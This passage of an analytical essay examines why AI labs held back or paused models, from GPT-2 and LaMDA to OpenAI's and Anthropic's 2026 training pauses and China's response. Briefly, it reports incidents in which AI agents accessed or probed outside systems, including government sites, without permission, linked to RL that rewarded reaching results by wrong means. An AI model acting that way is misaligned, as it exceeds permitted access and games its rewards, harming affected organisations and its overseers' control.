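This kind of restraint is fragile because any one group can end it for everyone by publishing its weights. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By the arithmetic used for the pause letter, if six groups are each 90 per cent likely to hold back, there is only a 53 per cent chance that all of them will. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI had been largely unable to learn how far other replications had got. They recommended that labs talk to one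 another more, since the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what the others publish.

Google profited indirectly from the replications. It gave Leahy and the Brown students free use of its AI chips. According to one student, Google wanted to show that researchers could train large models more easily on its chips than on Nvidia's. It asked the students to release their model quietly because it didn't want headlines about handing out "dangerous compute". A company can therefore undermine a competitor's restraint without releasing a model of its own.

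Holding back finished models did not slow research much. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still staging GPT-2's release, and the following year OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Labs that copied OpenAI's caution about publishing models could still build bigger ones as fast as before. The protection was also temporary. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20.

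### Google and LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. It had announced LaMDA in 2021 but offered the public only a limited version, through a test app, from August 2022. Competitors knew about LaMDA, especially after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that it was sentient. Some had inside knowledge of it, because senior researchers had left Google to found rivals such as Character.AI.

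Safety was only one of Google's reasons for waiting. A few days after ChatGPT's launch, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* explained that chatbots often gave wrong answers confidently, which would hurt a company that people trusted for facts. A chatbot also left less room for the advertisements that paid for Google's search engine. At a staff meeting that December, Pichai and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. It is hard to know how long Google would have waited if releasing LaMDA had clearly been good for business.

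Google's restraint did not lead OpenAI to hold back too. Inside Retail quotes a person who remembered a sudden order to "ship this in two weeks", and the result was ChatGPT. People who knew the company's plans have said some executives feared competitors would launch chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. If so, OpenAI moved quickly because it expected its competitors' restraint to end soon. In this, OpenAI resembled the defensive follower more than the opportunist, although it still took the market Google had left open.

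ChatGPT's success quickly ended Google's caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Google opened Bard, a chatbot that used a version of LaMDA, to the public in March 2023.

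### Whether the industry learned that caution is punished

Many people concluded from this that a company that waits will lose to one that doesn't, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) judged that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT, so Google seems to have lost the public's attention without being behind in research. The disadvantages of waiting also grew over time. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, pointed out in a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer that users' reactions to OpenAI's public models helped the company improve them. Some of Google's best researchers left, partly out of frustration that their work never became a product.

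But the lesson leaves out other causes. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in December 2025 that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people", but also that it had underinvested in the technology, which is a separate mistake from releasing it late (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin*). Pichai has said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line" anyway, and that it still had many problems. As chief executive of a company that had fallen behind, he had an interest in saying so, but Google's later products did have serious faults. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, recalls that Google's AI search summaries told users to eat glue and rocks.

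Waiting did not set Google back permanently. In December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini 3 was doing so well. Google had the money, chips and users to recover. A small company might not recover, so it would have more reason to fear waiting.

The large companies had been cautious because hasty releases could backfire. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of launch, after users provoked it into racist statements. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) argued that small companies and start-ups had much less to lose from such embarrassments, which explained why OpenAI went first. Going first did not guarantee success, however. Meta released its chatbot Blenderbot three months before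 ChatGPT, and few people cared. Yann LeCun said it was boring "because it was made safe", which suggests that Meta's cautious design hurt Blenderbot's reception even though the company had not delayed its release.

Google's case is also famous partly because a competitor overtook it. Suppose that developers delay 20 models and competitors overtake them in 4 of those cases. If people remember all 4 but only 2 of the other 16, two thirds of the delays they remember ended badly, although only a fifth of all the delays did. People tend to forget GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for about seven months of testing and which was still the best model available when it came out. GPT-4 is weak evidence that caution works, but it should be counted alongside Google's LaMDA.

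### A delay that hardly anyone heard of

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and chose not to release it. According to NDTV, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath in February 2026 that the company had worried a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race. Anthropic's decision could have delayed the public race by at most 11 months, because it began holding Claude back in 2022 and ChatGPT came out that November.

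The decision may have cost Anthropic a lot. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei calls it "very commercially expensive", and Inside Retail estimates that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. The delay accounts for only part of that time. Anthropic was also slower to work on reasoning models, for example, and Amodei moved researchers to them only around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's success.

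Anthropic did not announce at the time that it was holding Claude back, so the delay could hardly reassure anyone. In the assurance game, a follower slows down only if it becomes more confident that the leader will hold back. *Decoding Intentions* described the delay as a costly signal, but only in October 2023, when every large lab was already selling or building a chatbot. Some people have speculated that OpenAI had heard about Claude and launched ChatGPT sooner as a result. If they are right, OpenAI learned that Anthropic had a strong model but not that Anthropic meant to keep it private, which is the least reassuring combination.

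A secret delay can still do some good, because competitors can't feel threatened by a model they don't know about. Avoiding that threat was closer to Amodei's stated purpose, but secrecy conflicts with reassurance. To reassure competitors, a developer has to tell them it has a model worth withholding, and the announcement may make them hurry. GPT-2 is a small-scale example of this problem, since Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy had given the model a "mystique" and made replicating it more attractive.

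### Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. According to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), news of the model leaked on 26 March 2026 and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, including one that had survived in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing, so that they could fix such flaws before attackers found them. About 50 organisations had access by mid-May.

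Competitors knew far more about Mythos than they had about the first Claude. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes as the company's first for a model it was not selling to the public. The document reported that Mythos scored 93.9 per cent on a set of real programming problems, against 80.8 per cent for Anthropic's previous best model. A competitor could reasonably have read the announcement as a responsible warning, a boast or both.

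Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing, along with Nvidia, Apple and Amazon. Google Cloud also offered Mythos to selected customers while Google was building competing models. This cooperation between rivals required no restraint from Google, which gained an early defence for its own software and a product its customers wanted. It is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's caution made its competitors more cautious.

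There is little sign that any other developer held back a comparable model in response. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, too soon for Mythos to have had much influence on its development. OpenAI delayed another model, Astra, months later that year, but the gap makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's example had any effect. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, announced in August, may have been an attempt to match Mythos or just the next model on Zhipu's schedule.

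A competitor that had followed Anthropic in holding back a model could not have relied on Anthropic's restraint for long. WaveSpeed quoted Anthropic as saying from the start that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class safely. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model at the level of Mythos with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

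As with other delayed releases, Anthropic could keep using Mythos for its own research, while most competitors could not train their own models on its outputs. The restriction could therefore help Anthropic stay ahead as well as protect the public from attacks. Keeping Mythos off sale gave a competitor worried about Anthropic's lead no reason to relax.

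## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for safety reasons, but never all of it. They acted separately, without an agreement. No leading lab had been willing to pause when the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for it. The pauses between July and September followed incidents in which AI agents had accessed, or tried to access, outside computer systems without permission.

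| Company | What it stopped | When | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | July, then restored case by case | 18 August |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | two weeks, exact dates unpublished | 18 August |
| OpenAI | its largest planned RL run | still on hold on 18 August | 18 August |
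| Anthropic | higher-risk RL on unreleased models | "several weeks" in July and August | 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | stop on 25 September, restart on 23 October |
| Anthropic | its next pretraining run | from November to January | 30 November |

The last column matters most for understanding how competitors respond, because they can react only to a stop they have heard about. In several of these cases, the news came out when the stop was over or nearly over.

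### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. It later said it had responded to the incident immediately by stopping the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use internet tools. Since reinforcement learning depends on models producing answers, this must have halted a good deal of training too.

Altman mentioned a pause more than two weeks before OpenAI formally announced one on 18 August. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he had called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and had said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A week later, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*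 (2026). A competitor that read the news closely therefore knew in July that OpenAI had stopped some training, but not which training or for how long.

OpenAI had found a separate reason for caution in Astra, its next major model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Fortune pointed out that the rulebook committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold until it had worked out further safeguards. Part of the August slowdown therefore followed from a rule that OpenAI had written mostly in 2023, when no competitor had paused anything. But Axios reported that OpenAI was rewriting the rulebook, so competitors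 could not count on the same rule applying next time.

The Astra delay, announced on 7 August, lasted no more than a month. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a "significant number" of Astra workloads to more secure systems. Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown* places the model's launch days before an essay that Jakub Pachocki published on 6 September.

OpenAI described the two-week RL pause in the past tense, and 刘 wrote the next day that some of the work had already resumed. Mills and Sabin later wrote that OpenAI "had committed to" the two weeks, which sounds more like a promise. Going by OpenAI's wording, only the largest planned run and the remaining Astra work were clearly still stopped when competitors heard the news. A competitor that wanted to match the two-week pause would have started its own after OpenAI's had ended.

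### Anthropic's denial and its own pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but argued that it did not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development broadly. Its staff were heavily using Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the report, for coding and generating data.

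An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if everyone except Anthropic slowed down, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, since it was already roughly in the lead. This reverses the roles in the opportunistic prediction, because the leader would extend its lead while its followers held back. When OpenAI announced its pause the following week, Axios reported in its headline that OpenAI had blinked first.

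Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused too. In a post dated 31 August, which the press reported the next day, it wrote that it had stopped running higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models "for several weeks". It had also stopped outside tests of those models' hacking abilities, and had briefly stopped its own. Most RL had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review or a better monitoring tool.

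The post gives no starting date for the pause, but it is very unlikely to have begun before 21 July, because OpenAI's disclosure that day prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own incidents. If "several weeks" means at least three and most of the work had restarted by 31 August, the pause began by 10 August and ended no earlier than 11 August. So on 14 August, when Anthropic's public position was that it needed no pause, it was either still holding back part of its RL or had only just restarted it.

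The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a pause in some risky training environments is much narrower than a pause on the most capable models. But a competitor who relied on Anthropic's public position in mid-August would have concluded that Anthropic was using OpenAI's slowdown to pull ahead, even though some of Anthropic's own training had stopped.

### The endorsements of September and OpenAI's next stop

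In an essay of 6 September, Pachocki asked for coordinated limits on AI development whenever safety could not keep up. Mink noted that the essay did not specify a numerical trigger, the length of a pause or any arrangement for enforcement. Two days later, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI was describing how much AI had sped up its research while its chief scientist hoped for a slower industry. A trailing competitor had good reason to wonder whether OpenAI's overall pace had slowed at all.

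That week Altman told employees at a staff meeting that OpenAI might be able to coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs. Siddiqui, relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that Altman thought agreement would be hard because competitors might refuse. These remarks would fit a company in an assurance game that had little confidence in the others, but also one that wanted credit for a pause it did not expect to make.

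On Saturday 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and by the evening the heads or founders of three rival labs had publicly agreed with it. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at seven, saying that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman's post, reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. None of the four gave a date for stopping or slowing anything.

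Eight days later OpenAI paused training again, after another incident of its own. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted it as the company's second pause in three months. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that it lasted 11 days, shorter than the RL pause in the summer. Unlike in the summer, OpenAI also stopped using its frontier models internally. If those models were doing a growing share of its research, losing them for 11 days may have slowed the company more than pausing some RL for two weeks did.

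Reuters reported that OpenAI had barred internet access for training when it resumed. A restriction like this can outlast the pause and slow later work slightly, but competitors cannot measure by how much.

Within two weeks of the industry's most enthusiastic agreement up to that point, one lab was known to have stopped training, and it had a new accident to investigate. No rival is known to have joined it.

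### Why both labs stopped

The dates suggest that Anthropic was not reciprocating OpenAI's restraint when it paused that summer. Anthropic's pause had almost certainly begun by 10 August, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could have been responding to Altman's remark in July, but it would have been copying a pause whose scope and length it did not know.

Neither company cited the other's pause as a reason for its own or made its pause conditional on what the other did. In its post, Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which means a process that keeps competitors from racing to the bottom. It put its summer measures in the first category. Anthropic froze changes to RL environments in April, when no competitor was known to be pausing, and did not publicise the freeze until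 the end of August.

A common cause fits much better. Both companies had incidents within a few weeks, and both traced them partly to RL that rewarded models for getting a result by the wrong means. The assurance game can show why such an accident might lead a lab to stop even if it trusts its rivals no more than before. Under the original scores, a lab got 3 for racing alone and 2 if everyone raced, so slowing made sense only if the lab was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would slow too. Suppose an accident convinces the lab that racing is worth 1 point less in either case. If p is the probability that the rival slows, racing now scores 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, while slowing still scores 4p, so the lab needs to be only one-third sure. If the accident lowers the value of racing by 2 points instead, racing scores just p, and slowing is at least as good however little the lab trusts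 its rival. This assumes that the danger falls mainly on the lab whose own models misbehave, which seems fair for a break-in that brings bad publicity and angry victims.

OpenAI influenced Anthropic more through the accident than through the pause. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to investigate and had shown the need to harden its own test environments. It later used details from the disclosure to build simulations for its own models. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have found its incidents later, or not at all. A lab can apparently make a rival more careful by publishing its failures, without persuading the rival that it has slowed down.

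Meta also had an incident, which weakens the common-cause explanation. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reproduces a report that Meta disclosed the incident in early August and blamed it, as Anthropic had blamed its own, on a mistake in an outside company's test set-up. Meta is not publicly known to have paused training. Either a similar incident was not enough to make Meta stop, or Meta stopped quietly, as Anthropic did at first.

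The labs were quick to copy each other's openness. OpenAI disclosed its pause first and received a fair amount of praise, which probably made it less embarrassing for Anthropic to admit to its own 13 days later. Anthropic also planned a review by METR, which had already investigated OpenAI. In September, Altman adopted Amodei's idea of giving evaluators employee-like access on the day he read it, and by November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. There is no clear case of either lab copying the other's delay, which would require a greater sacrifice.

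Some people in the industry credited the labs' staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether the pauses were a success for the employees' letter on pacing. The letter can't explain OpenAI's first pause, which came immediately after the incident and before the letter appeared. But it may well have affected how long the slowdown lasted and both companies' choice to describe it as pacing.

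Staff could also exert pressure by leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Its heads of safety systems and ethics were among those who had recently left. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the media company Every, on "real concern internally" among researchers, who had found the problem more widespread than they first thought. Labs that didn't pause also faced pressure from staff, as employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the letter too.

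Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan thought they were competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. A share sale could encourage either caution or speed, because investors want to know that a company controls its models but also want it to grow. The planned sales explain the announcements better than they explain the pauses, since a company that wanted only the credit would have had no reason to keep quiet for weeks, as Anthropic did.

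The share-sale theory does not explain the later stops well. By the time OpenAI paused in September, Altman had ruled out a sale that year. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company announced its longest delay 11 days later, too late to impress the first buyers. No public evidence shows that Anthropic held back costly news until the sale was over, though one could suspect it.

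Together, the accidents are the best explanation for why the two labs stopped training. Staff pressure and the wish to look responsible probably influenced what the labs said about the pauses more than the decisions to pause. The case for reciprocity rests on the two pauses happening in the same summer.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, called the changes a good first step but objected to "ad hoc decisions to slow down". His objection matters for competition as well as safety. If a lab stops whenever something goes wrong and restarts when it has fixed the problem, its rivals can't predict either date, so they can't plan their own slowdown around it.

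### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

There is no public sign that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI stopped or postponed any training in response to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. They may still have slowed down, since Anthropic's pause also left no public trace for several weeks. But none of the three claimed to have paused, though such a claim would have been popular at the time.

Google was trying to catch up. Its Gemini 3 had frightened OpenAI at the end of 2025, but by the following summer Google was behind again. On 5 August it reorganised DeepMind. According to *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reported directly to Pichai, who wrote that DeepMind would focus on the areas where it still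 had to improve. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026) presented the changes as an attempt to regain the lead.

Hassabis's support for Amodei in September was less informative than it appeared, because he no longer ran the organisation whose training schedule would have had to change. He was still influential, and in July he had proposed a body to set standards for frontier models.

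Google's reorganisation is poor evidence that a follower took advantage of a leader's weakness. It came six days after Axios reported Altman's remark about a training pause, which is far too little time to plan such a change, and Google already had ample reason for it. Several senior researchers, including Jeff Dean, were leaving to found a company, and Gemini had been disappointing for months.

Musk's support was more surprising. Berkowitz observed that Musk had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls to slow down, although he had signed the 2023 letter while setting up xAI. When he agreed with Amodei, he was again running a company behind the leaders, and his agreement again committed him to nothing. A company in that position can endorse a slowdown at the frontier without giving anything up if it thinks the leaders will do the slowing.

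Meta was not among the endorsers on 12 September, although many of its employees wanted a way to slow the field and it had experienced the same kind of incident as the labs that paused. Its visible response to the events of that autumn was to release new models.

### The releases that followed

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, combines results from many tests into an Intelligence Index. Its rankings changed several times in the three months after the pauses became known:

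| Date in 2026 | Release | Standing on the index |
|---|---|---|
| early September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | below Gemini 4 Carbon by 28 October |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 points |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), for selected users | first |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | first, with 65 points |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | second |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

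OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer, and Google took first place in October. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a note by Artificial Analysis, reports four Google releases in seven weeks. The order of events alone might well suggest that Google used the pauses to overtake the other two companies.

Forecasts made that August would have strengthened this impression. *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026), an article from Tencent's technology desk, summarised the views of SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry analysis firm. SemiAnalysis gave Google almost no chance of regaining the lead and expected Meta and Musk's company to pass it by the end of the year. It also argued that Dean and his colleagues would never have left if they had believed in the next Gemini. Less than three months later, Gemini 4 Carbon led the index. In November, the version of Muse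 Wonder that Artificial Analysis tested, which was not Meta's strongest, was 21 points behind Fable 5.2.

The simplest explanation is that the forecasts were wrong. 肖 reported on 13 August that Google had already postponed Gemini 4 twice, so Google must have done much of the work on it before OpenAI announced any pause. Several releases close together may also mean that a lab finished versions of one long project at about the same time. Google's plans from early August would settle the question, but they are not public, and even specialists who followed the company closely had badly misjudged its prospects.

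More generally, a release is weak evidence of how fast a lab was moving in the weeks before it. Labs move faster now than when OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, but they still have to prepare a pretraining run, complete it, add RL and test the result. Suppose a rival decided on 18 August to bring forward its next pretraining run. If it needed one month to prepare, three for pretraining and two for RL and testing, it would release the new model in mid-February 2027. None of the releases in the table could have resulted from such a decision.

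Extra RL on an existing model could reach a release sooner. If it took two more months of training and one of testing, a decision made on 18 August would lead to a release on about 18 November. The models released in November might therefore include some response to the summer's pauses, but those released in September and October could include very little. The labs have not published the dates that would show whether any of these models include such a response.

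Altman had expected the pauses to set back later models, but the same lag makes that effect hard to see. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November, and it is unclear whether it would have come first without the pauses.

Comparing the companies also gives no useful estimate of how far a pause sets a company back, because there are so few of them and they differ so much in talent and computing power. Anthropic paused some of its RL and ranked first in mid-November. OpenAI, which is known to have paused more often, ranked second. Meta is not known to have paused at all and was far behind.

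### What stops of this length can show

A two-week pause would be hard to detect in test scores even if it stopped all progress. Epoch AI's figures imply gains of about 2 points a month on its general index, so a two-week pause would reduce progress by about 1 point, and the 11-day September pause by about 0.7. A single release can change scores by far more. On Artificial Analysis' index, which has a different scale, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points more than Gemini 4 Argon, the model just before it.

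A competitor's response would be even smaller. If a follower heard about a two-week pause on the first day and worked 20 per cent faster until the pause ended, it would gain 2.8 days. If it halved its pace instead, it would lose a week. Neither change would be visible in a release date that had already moved several times for other reasons.

In practice, no competitor had two weeks to respond. OpenAI's RL pause had ended, or nearly ended, when the company announced it, and Anthropic had resumed most of its RL before anyone outside knew it had stopped. In September, training restarted six days after OpenAI's announcement. Competitors who learn of a pause only afterwards can still see that the leader is willing to give up some time, which can make them a little more confident about the next pause, but they can't safely slow down during a pause they don't know about.

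The pauses show that a leading lab can stop some training without an agreement, so the argument that competition makes this impossible was too strong. They also show that a pause by one lab, or even a day of public agreement among four, does not automatically make the rest stop. We don't know whether the pauses led anyone to hurry, or to hold back in small ways without announcing it.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run gives competitors a better opportunity to respond, because they could know about most of it in advance. The company announced on 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks. Anthropic was also answering a challenge from David Sacks, a former Trump official, who in September had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

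Even this delay is a better test of whether rivals will show restraint than of whether they will try to catch up. A rival can decide to postpone a training run and announce it in an afternoon, but starting one early requires chips, data and tested designs, and six weeks may not be enough to arrange them. If no rival announces its own delay by mid-January, that will be modest evidence against reciprocal restraint. Evidence that rivals sped up might not appear until the models of spring 2027.

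## Would Chinese developers slow down if American ones did?

Two days after Anthropic announced its delay, senior Chinese AI advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected American calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Remarks like this support the most common objection to a one-sided slowdown, that Chinese companies would keep going after American ones stopped.

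### The objection at its strongest

In January 2026, ten months before he delayed his own company's training, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He thought AI was worth too much to them, economically and militarily, for them to give it up, and he saw no meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop.

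Amodei considers China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, and fears that its government could use a decisive lead to make repression at home permanent and to dominate other countries. If he is right, even a small increase in the chance of such a lead could outweigh the benefits of an American pause. For example, a pause that lowered the risk of a catastrophic accident by 2 percentage points but raised the chance of a decisive Chinese lead by 5 points would be worthwhile only if the accident were more than two and a half times as bad as the Chinese lead.

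Several people in the industry agree with him about China. Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* quotes Justin Boitano of Nvidia, who told POLITICO that if the United States slowed down, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could erode the country's lead. Both had commercial reasons for saying this, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta was trying to catch up. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen, a defence contractor, had the preferences of the assurance game but almost no trust in the other side. He would have preferred a global pause but thought that adversaries were moving too quickly.

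American officials have been just as firm. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Joseph Alm, a Homeland Security official, said of the labs, "We're not trying to slow them down." The government's main safety measure that summer was a voluntary programme that lets companies submit new models for security review 30 days before release.

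### Carrying on without catching up

Chinese developers could refuse to slow down and still fail to take the lead. They have far fewer chips than the Americans and learn a lot from American models, so they might struggle to advance as fast once they caught up. Amodei also relies on the chip shortage. He wants democracies to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give the democracies a few years' buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. In January he therefore ruled out a substantial slowdown but left room for a slight one, so a six-week delay may not contradict what he wrote.

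Chip controls make a pause safer for the leader but less attractive for a Chinese follower to join. In the assurance game, the follower scored 4 if both sides held back and 3 if it raced while the leader held back. If holding back would leave China short of chips and stuck in second place, its government might score that outcome at only 2.5. Racing would then be better whatever the Americans did, so a Chinese government that would have joined a pause between equals would refuse this one.

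In September, Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier drew a hostile response, including criticism from China's commerce ministry (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But the essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, so the response is weak evidence of how China would react to a plan without the chip controls.

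### Chinese opinion on the 2023 letter

In 2023 Chinese opinion on a pause was divided. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the pause letter himself, ran an online survey with colleagues within days of its publication. By 4 April, 566 people from across China had answered anonymously. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) gives these results:

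| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.4% |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.7% |
| Do not pause | 30.6% |
| A pause would have no effect | 29.5% |

Of all respondents, 33 per cent supported some kind of pause and 31 per cent opposed one. Opposition rose to 46 per cent among people who worked on large models. But 81 per cent of this group, and 91 per cent of all respondents, wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services.

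Americans seem to have been keener on a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* cites an estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities that 51 per cent of American adults would support one and 25 per cent would oppose it. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because nearly a third of the Chinese respondents chose the answer that a pause would not work, and some of them might have supported one that they expected others to observe. The Chinese sample also included many specialists and was not random. Above all, the Chinese survey's question was about a general pause, not about whether China should slow down if America did.

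Chinese companies were less divided. *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023), a China Daily column that favoured a pause, noted that leading technology firms did not want a pause or slowdown and promised instead to develop AI responsibly. None of these firms had a model as strong as GPT-4, so the proposed limit would have left them free to catch up. Their opposition is some evidence that followers do not always welcome a leader's pause, though they may have feared that a general slowdown would follow.

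### Reactions to the American proposals of 2026

Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai published one of the most detailed Chinese responses in June 2026, before the summer's pauses. They were answering Anthropic's 4 June report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which proposed that leading labs in several countries slow down together if each could verify that the others had. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares three days before the report and released two new models five days after it. It argues that labs can train models covertly in private data centres, that the technology would change during the negotiations, and that no agreement could cover every start-up and academic laboratory.

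The Fudan scholars also wrote that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. This supports Amodei's prediction about China, but they applied it to the United States too. They pointed to the American military's agreements to use AI from eight companies on classified networks, and to a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether a pause would cover that work. Yet in May, after President Trump visited Beijing, Fudan University (2026) had called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

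By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed real pauses, but this did little to soften the Chinese response. *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, said in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that the companies were still accelerating their work on computing power, new models and planned share sales. It accepted that AI raised legitimate safety concerns, but concluded that the American executives wanted to preserve their market dominance. The experts Qi interviewed for the same newspaper thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China.

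China's foreign ministry replied more briefly, promising to continue the "open, inclusive development of AI for the benefit of all". Darth Sahara (2026) took this to mean that Beijing saw no reason to pause, in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*, a report on a Russian technology site. Gao was blunter in December, when he opposed restrictions that hindered development "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

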